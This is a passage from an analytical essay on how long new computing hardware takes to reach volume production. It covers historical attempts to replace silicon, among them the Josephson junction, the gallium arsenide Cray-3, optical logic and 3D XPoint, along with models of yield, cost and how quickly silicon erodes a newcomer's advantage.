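| Science|Business | Paper from a European project | Patent application that cites it | 3.7 |
| Ahmadpoor and Jones | Paper | Patent application that cites it | about 6 |
| Mansfield | End of academic research | First commercial introduction | 6–7 |
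| Bastianin and colleagues | First order from CERN | Patent application | 5–8 |
| Cao and colleagues | Paper on computer interfaces | Patent that cites it | 10.5 |
| Marx and Fuegi | Paper in any field | Patent that cites it | 14.4–16.6 |
| Adams | Academic papers | Productivity growth | about 10 (computing and engineering), 20 (science) |
| National Academies | Computing research | Billion-dollar industry | 10–20 |
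| Lee | First laboratory prototype | Ubiquity | about 30 |
| Gross and colleagues | Invention | Widespread deployment | 20 to almost 70 |
| Comin and Mestieri | Invention | Adoption in the average country | 44 |

The same invention could have a lag of 7, 15, 30 or 44 years, depending on what is measured. Suppose a university finishes its research on a new device in year 0, and a company sells the first product in year 7. Other inventors cite the original paper in their patents between years 3 and 30, and on average in year 15. By year 30, most households in the country where the device was invented own one. Some countries adopt it early and others very late, with the average in year 44.

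None of the studies in the table measures the lag to volume production, the event that matters most for supplying data centres. Mansfield's lag ends before that event and Lee's ends after it, which suggests a lag to volume production of between 7 and 30 years. The silicon technologies' median of 24.5 years is towards the upper end of that range, which is plausible for products that need a new factory process.

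### Inventions that never arrive

Nearly all these averages leave out failures. Mansfield asked about products that firms had introduced, and a paper that no patent cites has no citation lag. Cao and colleagues found that patents had cited 20.1 percent of the papers from their four conferences, and they put the share for science as a whole at about 1.5 percent. If fewer than half of all papers ever lead to a patent, a median lag for all papers cannot be calculated. Many papers are not meant to lead to a patent, though, and patents will still cite some recent papers.

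A forecaster therefore needs to know both *p*, the chance that a technology ever reaches the market, and *F(t)*, the share of successful technologies that do so within *t* years. The chance of arrival within *t* years is *p* × *F(t)*. For example, if 40 percent of promising devices eventually succeed, and half of the successes take 15 years or less, the chance that a given device reaches the market within 15 years is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. Lag studies estimate *F(t)* but provide very little information about *p*.

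### Whether lags are getting shorter

Mansfield's average lag fell from about 7 years in his first survey to about 6 in his second, but the surveys covered different innovations, so such a small drop may not mean that lags were shortening. Among patents that cite research on computer interfaces, the median lag kept rising until 2014. This does not fit Gray's belief in 1999 that the internet boom was shortening the usual ten years from research to product, though he may have been right about websites.

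*Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016), by contrast, found that lags shortened for physics papers that attracted little notice for years and then became widely cited. The average time to a first patent citation was 13.7 years, and it fell by about five years between papers from the early 1980s and papers from the early 1990s. The groups are small, with only 19 papers in the last one. Right-censoring could also explain part of the fall, because by 2016 a paper from 1994 had had at most 22 years to be cited in a patent, while a paper from 1980 had had 36.

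According to Clancy, Comin and Mestieri found that inventions now reach a new country sooner than they used to but may take longer to spread widely once there, which suggests that both sides may be partly right. If the same holds for computing hardware, a new processor could reach its first buyers sooner than earlier ones did but still be slow to reach most data centres.

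## Computing technologies that were demonstrated but did not replace silicon

An estimate of *p*, the chance that a technology ever reaches the market, has to include the failures that lag studies leave out. Some technologies worked in the laboratory but never reached the market, and others reached customers but then lost to silicon. Several had large budgets and very good engineers.

### Superconducting computers at IBM

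A superconductor loses all electrical resistance when it is cold enough, and the metals used in these projects had to be close to absolute zero. The first computer switch to use this effect was MIT's *cryotron*, a coil of superconducting wire around a straight one. A small current in the coil could stop the resistance-free current in the straight wire. IBM had about 100 people working on the cryotron. According to *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016), a history of IBM's later superconducting work, General Electric had a cryotron memory circuit by 1961 that was at least as sophisticated as some silicon circuits of the time. Within about a year, General Electric and most of its rivals gave up because silicon integrated circuits worked at room temperature and looked far easier to mass-produce. IBM ended its cryotron work in 1965.

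By then a better superconducting switch existed. In the early 1960s Brian Josephson, a student at Cambridge, predicted that pairs of electrons could tunnel without resistance through a very thin insulator between two superconductors. This structure, the *Josephson junction*, has two states, one in which it carries current with no voltage across it and one in which the voltage is about a thousandth of a volt. In 1966 Juri Matisoo of IBM, using borrowed equipment left over from the cryotron project, showed that a junction could switch between the two in under a billionth of a second. By 1967 he had a circuit that stored one bit.

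IBM built a research programme around the device. The US National Security Agency, which wanted faster machines for breaking Soviet codes, agreed in 1972 to pay about a quarter of the cost. In 1977 IBM's director of research, Ralph Gomory, enlarged the project to find out whether a Josephson computer could ever be a commercial product. At its peak in the early 1980s, the project employed around 125 people and cost about $20 million a year.

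In 1980 Emerson Pugh, an IBM manager, led a formal comparison of Josephson chips with the silicon chips that IBM expected to have over the next 15 years. His team estimated that a Josephson chip might one day be three to six times as fast at the same power. It also described *punch-through*, a fault in which a gate occasionally failed to reset. Every gate had to reset at the end of each clock cycle, so in a machine with a million gates running a billion cycles a second, even one failure in 10¹⁵ resets would mean an error about once a second.

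Silicon had also improved more than anyone expected when the project began. One of IBM's silicon specialists estimated that Josephson technology had at most a threefold advantage and thought this was too small to justify the project as it stood. At the end of 1980, a task force voted 12 to 3 to cancel the project.

Joseph Logue, one of the three, thought the project was so badly managed that nobody could tell whether the technology or the management was at fault. Most of the veterans Mody met reject that description, but they agree that basic choices, such as whether to make the junctions from lead or niobium, stayed open for a long time. Gomory put Logue in charge for two years. Under him, the researchers built a small fabrication line in their own laboratory and a true pilot line at an IBM factory site, about 15 years after the first device.

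Pugh then repeated the comparison and this time got a clear answer. Fixing punch-through would make the chips slower, and the memory cells looked hard to shrink much further. IBM cancelled the project on 23 September 1983, after spending about $250 million in 2016 dollars. The project's veterans have all come to accept the decision, but they still disagree about whether memory, punch-through or silicon's progress was the main reason.

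Japan's government funded a similar effort from 1981 to 1989. Tech Monitor reported that NEC made a memory chip five times faster than the fastest silicon equivalent, and that Fujitsu made a 4-bit processor 25 times faster than its silicon counterparts. *A multichip superconducting microcomputer ETL-JC1* (Takada, Nakagawa and colleagues, 1991) then described the first Josephson computer that could run a stored program. It was a 4-bit machine with one kilobit of working memory, while ordinary desktop computers of the time handled 32 bits and had megabytes. The switches were extremely fast, but nobody had built a useful computer with them. Mody reports that the Japanese programme reached the same conclusion as IBM's.

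The junction has been used outside computing since 1964, as the basis of very sensitive magnetic sensors. These sensors are now used in fields from astronomy to epilepsy research.

### Gallium arsenide and the Cray-3

Gallium arsenide got closer to the market. Electrons move through this semiconductor faster than through silicon, and its logic circuits could be up to three times as fast as silicon circuits with features of the same size. But its wafers were smaller and more expensive, and nobody had a workable way to make the insulated-gate transistors that most silicon chips now use.

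The US defence research agency DARPA paid for the first gallium arsenide transistor of this general family, built at the California Institute of Technology in the early 1960s, according to Compound Semiconductor's *DARPA rattles up a half century*. Logic circuits took much longer because the voltage at which each transistor switched off varied too widely for them to work together reliably. In the 1970s a group at Rockwell cut this variation by a factor of 20 or more by firing ions into the wafer instead of etching away material to separate the devices.

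DARPA's director agreed to fund large circuits only if Rockwell could show a gate that used less than a milliwatt. Rockwell had just moved Richard Eden and a colleague off the project, so they worked on the problem at night and on weekends. They met the target with devices small enough to fit in the strips of wafer where the saw would later cut the chips apart. DARPA then paid $5.47 million for a larger circuit, which the team finished in September 1980, five months late.

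Hewlett-Packard moved a gallium arsenide process into production in 1981, according to Van Tuyl's *Early GaAs IC Recollections* (2024). The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that a Harris subsidiary had been selling gallium arsenide chips since February 1984, mostly for communications, and that a Ford subsidiary was planning a high-volume factory. Two start-ups, GigaBit Logic and Vitesse, were competing to supply digital chips for computers.

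Seymour Cray, who had designed the fastest computers in the world for most of two decades, made the biggest bet on those digital chips. He wanted the Cray-3 to be 12 times as fast as its predecessor, with a factor of three coming from gallium arsenide and a factor of four from using more processors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Genius Hits Snag* (1995), his company, Cray Research, thought the plan too risky and in 1989 spun the project off as a separate firm, Cray Computer, with a $100 million investment.

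Cray chose the more demanding of the two main ways to use the material. According to Smith (1995), in *Cash-Starved Cray Computer Closes, Seeks Chapter 11*, this caused long delays, and the firm eventually acquired its own foundry, where it spent more time getting an acceptable yield from the brittle, unfamiliar material. The firm's only customer, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cancelled its order in December 1991 after the firm missed its delivery and performance targets.

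The finished machine worked. In May 1993 the firm lent one to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, which used it to simulate the atmosphere and oceans. It had four processors and the fastest clock of any supercomputer then available, according to NCAR's *CCC Cray-3*. One of the centre's models exposed a fault in the square-root circuit, which gave a wrong answer for about one input in 64,000. The firm corrected the hardware three months later.

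But Cray's old company had meanwhile brought out the C90, a silicon machine of similar performance, and the intelligence agencies and national laboratories preferred a supplier that was unlikely to go bankrupt. Cray Computer had spent more than $200 million without a sale when it filed for bankruptcy in March 1995. Smith points out that the firm could expect to build about a dozen machines, while many rivals were moving towards hundreds a year. Spread over twelve machines, $200 million comes to nearly $17 million each, before manufacturing costs.

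Gallium arsenide did become a large business in radio. Between 1988 and 1995 DARPA spent half a billion dollars on gallium arsenide chips for radar and communications, much of it on finding out what limited the yield. Cordless telephones began using the chips to amplify the radio signal in the early 1990s, and mobile phones followed. Eden told Compound Semiconductor that this was the last use he would have guessed. Fred Schindler, who worked on such chips at Raytheon in the 1980s, recalls people joking that gallium arsenide would always be the technology of the future. Factories now make billions of the chips a year. *Progress in gallium arsenide semiconductors*, by an IBM researcher, had already described the material as making a place for itself "not by supplanting silicon but by complementing it".

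Gallium arsenide radio chips took about 30 years from the material's first transistor to reach a mass market, which is within the range for changes to silicon. Digital gallium arsenide chips reached customers sooner but never displaced silicon. Vitesse kept trying for longer than most companies. In 1993 it won $2 million from ATP, a federal programme, to develop faster processors and telecommunications chips, and added $4.6 million of its own, according to the programme's own account, *Gallium Arsenide*. Vitesse later turned to chips for optical networks.

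### Digital optical computing at Bell Labs

AT&T's Bell Labs tried to build an optical replacement for the transistor. In 1984, David Miller and colleagues introduced its basic part, the self-electro-optic effect device (SEED). The device contains a stack of very thin semiconductor layers that absorb more or less light depending on the voltage across them. The absorbed light produces a current, which changes the voltage. This feedback gives the device two stable states, so it can hold a bit.

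A later version connected two such stacks in series, and the stronger of two beams set its state. A second pair of beams then read out that state. Because the second pair could be much stronger than the first, each device could drive the next, a basic requirement for logic that many earlier optical switches had not met.

In January 1990 a group under Alan Huang demonstrated an optical processor built from four arrays of 32 devices each. Lasers, lenses and mirrors on a laboratory table carried signals between the arrays. Huang hoped that such machines might eventually run a thousand times faster than electronic ones, since light beams can cross without disturbing each other and thousands can pass through one lens. The demonstration processor ran at about a million cycles a second, while an ordinary desktop computer of the time ran at 25 million or more and had hundreds of thousands of transistors.

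Faster devices would not have closed the gap, because a SEED was many times larger than a transistor and needed a laser to power it, every beam had to land within a few micrometres of its target, and there was no compact optical memory to hold programs and data. Rolf Landauer and Robert Keyes, the IBM physicists best known for criticising unconventional computers, were sceptical of optical logic for similar reasons. Keyes had been more hopeful about Josephson junctions, which he described in 1975 as the most likely route to a much faster computer. Ten years later, he wrote that the limits of such technologies "must be discovered by expensive experience" (quoted in Mody).

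The Bell Labs researchers moved on to telephone switching and then to attaching their optical devices to silicon chips. This arrangement, in which silicon does the computing and light only carries the data, has since done much better commercially than optical logic.

### Carbon nanotubes, 3D XPoint and analogue AI chips

Three more recent technologies are at different stages, and two could still succeed. A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a tube. Transistors made from nanotubes could in principle switch faster and use less energy than silicon ones. Researchers built the first nanotube transistor in 1998, and a Stanford team made a very simple computer with 178 of them in 2013. In 2019 an MIT group presented RV16X-NANO, a 16-bit processor that had more than 14,000 nanotube transistors and ran a short program.

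The main obstacle was purity, because some nanotubes behave like metal and never switch off. A large processor would normally need a supply with no more than about one metallic tube in a hundred million. The MIT group found that some combinations of logic gates tolerate metallic tubes better than others. Designing with those combinations allowed it to use nanotubes with about one metallic tube in ten thousand, a purity that suppliers could already provide. In 2020 the group reported making nanotube transistors at the SkyWater foundry, on equipment that also processes silicon. SkyWater has since produced chips with a layer of nanotube transistors on top of silicon ones. But nanotube processors are still not made in volume, 28 years after the first nanotube transistor.

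3D XPoint, a type of memory, failed much later in its development. Intel and Micron announced it in 2015 as up to 1,000 times faster than flash, the standard storage chip, and ten times denser than ordinary working memory. Intel began selling it as Optane in 2017, two years after the announcement. But it cost much more than flash and was slower than working memory, and programs needed changes to make good use of it. Too few customers bought it to bring the price down. Micron withdrew in 2021 and sold the factory, and in 2022 Intel wound the business down and wrote off $559 million of inventory.

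Analogue in-memory chips are closer to AI. A neural network mostly multiplies inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. A digital chip spends much of its energy fetching the weights from memory. An analogue chip stores each weight as an electrical conductance *G* in a memory cell and applies the inputs as voltages *V*. Each cell passes a current equal to *G* × *V*, and the currents on a shared wire add up by themselves, so column *j* delivers

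*I*ⱼ = Σᵢ *G*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢ

in one step. The weakness is precision. Conductances drift and differ from cell to cell, and the circuits that turn the currents back into digital numbers can use up much of the energy saved.

Mythic, an American company founded in 2012, built such chips from flash memory cells and aimed them at cameras and other small devices. It ran out of money in late 2022 after raising about $160 million. A small funding rescue in 2023 kept it in business, and in December 2025 it announced another $125 million in funding. At the start of 2026, it had not yet shown that its chips sell in volume. EnCharge AI, a rival from Princeton, announced a chip in 2025 that adds up charge on capacitors, which vary less than flash cells do.

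### The search for a new switch

Most of these projects began with a particular device that somebody wanted to use. In the 2000s, the semiconductor industry instead organised the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative to search for any device that could succeed the silicon transistor. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), a doctoral thesis based on archives and interviews, covers the history of this programme.

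According to a 2003 analysis that its planners relied on, every switch that works by moving electric charge faces much the same limit on heat. If so, a transistor made from a new material would be at best a modest improvement. The planners wanted a device that represents a bit in some other way, such as by the spin of an electron, and that would be ready for industry to take over by 2020.

Research began in 2006 and eventually involved 34 universities. Jeff Welser of IBM, the first director, told Khan that professors didn't believe the companies at first. After years of industry funding, they were used to proposing things that would be useful soon, so they kept offering ordinary transistors made from new materials. The inventors' performance estimates also proved unreliable. From 2009 the programme made them describe in detail how their devices would carry out a standard operation, such as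 an addition, and compared the speed, energy use and area of the resulting circuits.

These comparisons were still partly guesswork, since few of the devices had working prototypes. Several devices appeared to have an advantage in more complex operations. But Intel researchers found in 2015 that, for a given new device, the wiring between switches accounted for the largest share of the delay and energy use, so a better switch alone would not make a much better computer. More researchers came to think that the new devices might never compete directly with silicon and would be useful only with new wiring and new computer designs.

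Khan attributes the lack of a successor partly to the difficulty of the science and partly to how industry and government organised the work. The programme's members were chip manufacturers. It did not include specialised chip designers, equipment makers or the large buyers of chips, so it could not work on the whole system. No government agency took the lead, either. Funding averaged about $20 million a year, whereas Paolo Gargini, then at Intel, had earlier proposed an institute with about $600 million. Even IBM's Josephson project had cost more than $50 million a year at 2016 prices.

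Buyers also found other ways to get faster chips. Google claimed that a silicon chip specialised for AI gave a hundredfold improvement on some measures, although the chip used an older manufacturing process. When Khan finished in 2017, it was uncertain whether any of the initiative's devices would reach the market. The 2020 target has since passed, and the gate-all-around transistors that the leading foundries adopted afterwards are still made of silicon.

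### Why the projects failed

The finished cases had several problems each, and the problems fed into one another.

| Technology | Did silicon catch up? | Missing component | Yield or reliability | First market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josephson computer | Yes, by 1983 | Dense, fast memory | Gates failed to reset | Code-breaking, but no finished machine to sell |
| Gallium arsenide logic | Yes, with the C90 | None decisive | Low chip yields delayed the Cray-3 | One order, later cancelled |
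| Bell Labs optical logic | Silicon was ahead throughout | Optical memory | Beams hard to align | None |
| 3D XPoint | Flash stayed much cheaper | Software written for it | Not decisive | Too small to lower the price |

Any technology that fails to replace silicon has by definition lost to it, so "silicon caught up" fits almost every row but explains less than it seems to. It is more useful to ask what would have changed the result. For the Cray-3, arriving two years earlier would probably have been enough. Smith thinks none of its burdens would have been fatal if the machine had been clearly faster than its rivals when it appeared. It was due in 1991 but arrived in 1993, at about the same time as the C90. Poor yields were one of the main reasons for the delay, which gave silicon the time it needed to catch up.

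Nobody could build the memory for the Josephson computer, although it had a patient customer in the National Security Agency and enough money for a pilot line. More time would probably not have helped, since the Japanese programme continued for six years after IBM stopped and ended with a 4-bit machine. 3D XPoint worked and went into production, but it failed because it was never cheap enough for the market it needed. Nobody could have predicted that failure from a high manufacturing readiness level.

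### What base rate the cases support

Keyes wrote in 2008 that no solid-state rival to the transistor had appeared in the four decades since it replaced the vacuum tube. That record is now about six decades long. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that, because transistors have no real successor, AI able to do nearly all human work by 2043 would almost certainly run on them.

No rival technology has replaced silicon in sixty years, but it is better to count attempts than years, because a year in which nobody tries to build a rival computer is very little evidence of whether one would succeed. If a serious attempt means at least 100 people trying to build a general-purpose computer from something other than silicon, three of the cases here qualify: IBM's cryotron, IBM's Josephson project and the Cray-3.

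Three failures are consistent with a wide range of success rates. Even if such projects succeeded 63 percent of the time, three in a row would fail about 5 percent of the time. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes and *n* the number of attempts. With no successes in three attempts, this gives 20 percent. Most of that figure comes from the formula's starting assumption that all success rates are equally likely. The estimate also depends on where the count starts. This count begins just after the transistor replaced the vacuum tube, and including that success would raise the estimate to 33 percent.

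There are good reasons to lower the estimate. Companies made few serious attempts to replace silicon partly because they had looked at the alternatives and expected them to lose. The industry's reviews in 2001 and 2003 found no emerging device likely to beat silicon on speed, energy, density and cost together. Those rejected ideas are also failures of a sort, though they cost little. The three large projects had already survived this kind of selection, so a typical laboratory demonstration should have a worse chance than they did. However, all three competed with silicon while it was improving unusually fast, and a new substrate would have a better chance if that improvement slowed.

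A computing technology with a working device and substantial funding has perhaps a 5 to 20 percent chance of replacing silicon in general-purpose computing. This starting estimate is a judgement, and there are too few cases to narrow it. For a device that exists only in a published paper, the chance is probably well below 5 percent.

Gallium arsenide, Josephson junctions and the Bell Labs devices did not replace silicon, but all three succeeded at jobs that silicon did badly or could not do at all. Gallium arsenide now sells in the billions, Josephson junctions became sensors, and the Bell Labs devices led to ways of moving data with light. This kind of success is more common than replacing silicon, and it is all a new processor would need if it took over one computationally demanding task and left the rest to silicon.

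## Yield, cost and a competitor that keeps improving

The Josephson circuits, the Cray-3 and 3D XPoint all worked but lost to silicon because of yield, cost or timing. Simple models show how large each of these obstacles can be, even for a device that works perfectly in the laboratory.

### Defects and chip area

A speck of dust or a flaw in one layer can ruin a chip. Let *D* be the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre of wafer and *A* the area of the chip, so that the average chip has *AD* defects. Now divide the chip into *n* tiny patches, each with a chance *AD*/*n* of containing a defect. If defects fall independently, all the patches are clean with probability (1 − *AD*/*n*)ⁿ. As *n* grows, this approaches

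*Y* = exp(−*AD*)

where *Y* is the yield. A large AI chip has an area of about 8 cm². With 0.1 defects per cm², its yield is exp(−0.8), or 45 percent. With 1 defect per cm², it is exp(−8), or 0.03 percent, which is one good chip in about 3,000.

Mature silicon production lines can achieve low defect densities. AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* reports that TSMC's 7 nm process had 0.09 defects per cm² three quarters after volume production began. It describes anything below 0.5 as usually good, but at 0.5 only 2 percent of 8 cm² chips would work.

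A manufacturer can introduce a new kind of transistor without increasing defects. TSMC's 2 nm process was its first with gate-all-around transistors, yet two quarters before mass production it had fewer defects than the 3, 5 and 7 nm processes had at the same stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. TSMC already had most of the machines and staff it needed. Computing hardware that needs its own production line would not have that advantage.

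The exponential formula is too pessimistic for large chips, as an engineer named Murphy found in 1964. Defects tend to cluster, so some chips get many and others escape. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for processors assembled from several chips, uses a formula that allows for this:

*Y* = (1 + *AD*/*c*)⁻ᶜ

A smaller *c* means stronger clustering. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* (Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan) gives typical values of about 0.3 to 7, and clustering hardly matters above 4 or 5. The table shows the yield of an 8 cm² chip.

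| Defects per cm² | No clustering | Moderate clustering (*c* = 2) | Strong clustering (*c* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 51% | 56% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 4% | 11% |

With clustering, the dirtier process is no longer hopeless, but it still wastes around nine chips in ten or more.

Designers can also split the 8 cm² design into four chips of 2 cm². At 1 defect per cm², the yield of each smaller chip is 14 percent, even without clustering. The maker tests the chips before assembly, so a defect wastes a quarter as much silicon as it would in the undivided design. But assembly causes losses of its own. For an ordinary single chip, *Chiplet Actuary* multiplies the yields of the wafer, the chip, the packaging and the final test. If each of these four yields is 90 percent, the overall yield is 66 percent. A processor that needs optical fibres aligned to its edge, or wiring that works near absolute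 zero, has more steps that can fail.

### When every component has to work

The yield can also be calculated from the number of components. If each of a circuit's *n* components works with probability *q*, and the circuit fails when any one of them fails, the yield is *q*ⁿ. Suppose *q* is 99.9 percent.

| Components | Yield |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

A laboratory that builds 100-component circuits and finds that nine in ten circuits work might not think it has a yield problem. But a 10,000-component product made from the same components with the same care would almost never work. To raise its yield to 37 percent, the failure rate per component would have to fall tenfold.

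Silicon is far ahead by this measure. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, contains about 80 billion transistors. For half of such chips to have no faulty transistors, each transistor's chance of failing would have to be below about one in 115 billion. In practice, chipmakers can tolerate some faults because they design the chip to work without the faulty parts.

In an analogue processor, a component can also fail by being inaccurate. A component that is 2 percent off may pass an electrical test and still make the answer wrong.

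### Redundancy, repair and tuning

Redundancy means building more parts than the chip needs. Suppose a designer arranges the 10,000 components as 100 identical rows of 100, and one bad component makes its row useless. Each row works about 90 percent of the time, so the chance that all 100 work is still almost zero. Adding 10 spare rows raises the chance of getting at least 100 working rows to about half, and adding 20 raises it to over 99 percent.

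The spare rows require 20 percent more area, switches to route signals around the bad rows, and time to find them. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the switches always work and that rows fail independently. A fault in something all the rows share, such as the power supply, would still ruin the chip. Spare rows help only if one row can replace another. If the signal has to pass through every component in turn, there may be no way around a bad one.

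Makers of memory chips test each chip, then use a laser or a pulse of current to change its connections permanently so that spare rows replace faulty ones. This repair fixes only the faults that the test finds. A component that fails after a year in a data centre needs a different remedy, such as spare capacity that the system can switch on automatically.

Tuning corrects components that work but have slightly the wrong value. Many optical parts respond to a particular wavelength, and a waveguide that is a nanometre too wide shifts that wavelength. A small heater beside the waveguide can shift it back, but may have to stay on for as long as the chip runs. If 10,000 components each needed 10 milliwatts, the heaters would use 100 watts, compared with 700 watts for a whole H100 at full load. Each heater also needs a control circuit, and somebody has to find the right setting for each chip. A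 doctoral student can spend an hour on this in a laboratory, but at an hour per chip, one test machine running continuously would need more than 11 years to tune 100,000 chips.

These remedies are hard to add late because they change the chip's layout and size. Du, Huang and Zardini (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* that teams still often make decisions about a processor's software, layout and fabrication in separate stages with little feedback between them, although a chip's area affects both its yield and its cost.

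### What a good chip costs

Suppose it costs $10,000 to process a wafer with room for 60 of the 8 cm² chips. At a yield of 45 percent, each good chip costs about $370. At 0.03 percent, the factory needs about 50 wafers to get one good chip, so that chip costs roughly $500,000.

The maker also has fixed costs, which are the same whether it sells ten chips or a million. A chip factory can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2025). A company that uses a foundry avoids that cost but still has to design the chip and its package, and buy or develop equipment to test them. It also has to qualify the product, which includes running many samples under heat and stress for months to estimate how long they will last, and write compilers and libraries so that existing programs run. If these costs total $500 million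 and each chip costs another $1,000 to make, the average cost is $51,000 per chip for 10,000 chips and $1,500 for a million.

Costs also tend to fall with experience. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of building aircraft fell as output grew. *Wright's law* generalises this pattern. Each doubling of cumulative output, meaning all the units ever made, cuts the unit cost by a fixed share. In symbols, the *n*th unit costs

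*C*(*n*) = *C*₁*n*⁻ᵇ

where *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit, and each doubling multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. A 20 percent cut per doubling corresponds to *b* ≈ 0.32.

This helps a newcomer because its first doublings come quickly, while an established maker may need years to double its total output. But somebody has to cover the losses on the early units. Suppose a company has made 1,000 new processors, the latest of which cost $10,000 to make, and an equally capable silicon chip sells for $1,000. If the newcomer's cost falls 20 percent each time its total output doubles, it reaches $1,000 after about 1.3 million units. If it sells every unit at the silicon price until then, it loses about $600 million. If the silicon chip sells for $500 instead, the newcomer has to make 11 million units and loses about $2.6 billion, more than four times as much.

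Makers of silicon chips have room to cut prices. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that TSMC's gross margin was about 59 percent in mid-2022, so it could have more than halved its prices and still covered its direct production costs. The companies that design the chips add their own margins. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that at the end of 2025 Google's TPU v6e chip gave about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays manufacturing partners for its chips, while Nvidia's customers pay a market price. A newcomer whose chip gave 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's would only have matched Google's.

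### How long an advantage lasts

Silicon also improves while the newcomer is working on its yield and cost. If a new processor starts with *R* times silicon's price-performance and then stays as it is, and silicon improves by a fraction *g* each year, the advantage lasts

*T* = ln *R* / ln(1 + *g*)

years. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, gives the rate for leading AI hardware in the title. At 30 percent a year, a tenfold advantage is gone after about 9 years.

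Epoch AI's newer estimate is 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At 49 percent, the same advantage lasts just under 6 years, with a range of 4.5 to 7.5 years across the interval.

| Advantage at the start | Years it lasts at 30% a year | Years it lasts at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 8.8 | 5.8 |
| 100 times | 17.6 | 11.5 |

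The six silicon technologies took a median of 12.5 years to reach volume manufacture, even when timed from a late prototype. If silicon improved by 49 percent a year, it would erase a new processor's hundredfold advantage in about 11.5 years, which is less than that median.

The increase from 30 to 49 percent doesn't prove that silicon is improving faster, because the two estimates measure different things. The older one used Epoch AI's release prices for leading chips, including a share of the server's cost. The newer one divides the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid, so it also rises when buyers move to better-value chips. It covers only three years, in which price-performance grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At 6 percent a year, silicon would take about 40 years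 to catch up with a competitor that had a tenfold advantage.

A comparison over a longer period gives some support for the higher rate. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 from 2016. That is also an improvement of about 49 percent a year over nine years, but the comparison covers only two chips and uses peak performance rather than performance on real programs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives 49 percent.

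Many experts had expected slower progress. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review says the cost per transistor began to level off around 2012. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that price-performance was improving by 26 to 27 percent a year, and they expected that rate to fall, mainly because transistors were shrinking more slowly. But they found that packing transistors more densely accounted for only part of the gain from Nvidia's A100 to its H100. The rest came from a higher clock speed and from designs that got more operations out of each transistor. So the price of computation can keep falling for some time after the price of a transistor stops falling. A new substrate would have a better chance if silicon stalled, but Epoch AI's figures showed no stall up to the end of 2025.

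The formula's result also depends on whether the advantage is measured for the new chip alone or for the whole job. If a new chip does 80 percent of a job at a tenth of the cost and ordinary chips do the rest, the whole job costs 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 of what it did before. The real advantage is then 3.6 times, which lasts about three years if ordinary chips improve by 49 percent a year. Device measurements that leave out memory, conversion and control overstate the advantage in this way.

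However, the formula applies only if the new processor never improves. If it improves by a fraction *h* each year, the denominator becomes ln(1 + *g*) − ln(1 + *h*). A tenfold advantage then lasts about nine years if *h* is 15 percent and silicon improves by 49 percent a year, and it lasts indefinitely if the new processor improves as fast as silicon.

Software improves faster than either. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with a leading language model fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. A new processor that can run the same models also gets most of the benefit of better algorithms, so it doesn't have to beat this rate. A processor that can run only older models would fall behind very quickly.

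### The tall ladder

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that a new computing technology can improve quickly before it has anything to sell. They compare developing a technology to climbing a ladder. Silicon climbed one rung at a time from the 1960s, and sales at each rung paid for the next. A new technology would have to climb much faster to catch up, and it would lack those early sales because there is no longer a market for transistors that are "expensive and crummy".

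To illustrate this, they imagine a brilliant scientist who unveils a working DNA computer chip in 2027 and wants to get it into an iPhone. The first chips will be poor and expensive. It will take years to expand production, years to win Apple's trust, and years to write the compilers and learn to design for the new chip. The scientist also has to win a price war with TSMC, and Apple plans its phones years ahead.

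The argument depends on four premises:

1. The first versions of a new processor will be worse value than the silicon of their day.
2. A technology needs sales in order to improve quickly.
3. Nobody will buy a processor that is worse value than silicon.
4. Investors will not pay for long enough to replace the missing customers.

The yield and cost calculations strongly support the claim that early versions will be poor value. Using an existing foundry can reduce the problem, but only if the device suits the foundry's process. Silicon, for instance, emits light very poorly, and the materials that emit it well are difficult to combine with silicon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for this kind of help, pointing out that early cars used roads and wheels that people had developed for carriages.

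A technology can improve before it is sold. *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) examined 13 technologies whose cost or performance improved significantly before anyone produced them commercially, including quantum computers and superconducting Josephson junctions. Research achieved these improvements by creating new materials, changing the production process or making features smaller.

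However, Funk and Magee studied technologies that had improved, so their sample can't show how often this happens. Fast improvement in a laboratory also doesn't mean that a product will follow. Funk later concluded in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that few technologies based on recent science had succeeded commercially. He looked at the sales of technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had picked between 2001 and 2005 as future breakthroughs. Of the 33 for which he found figures, 14 had sales of less than $100 million. Micro-photonics was one of the better performers, with $5 billion to $10 billion. Research can make a device faster or smaller, but some problems show up only in production or in use. A weaker version of the premise therefore holds. Although a technology can improve without sales, it probably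 needs them to become a reliable, cheap product.

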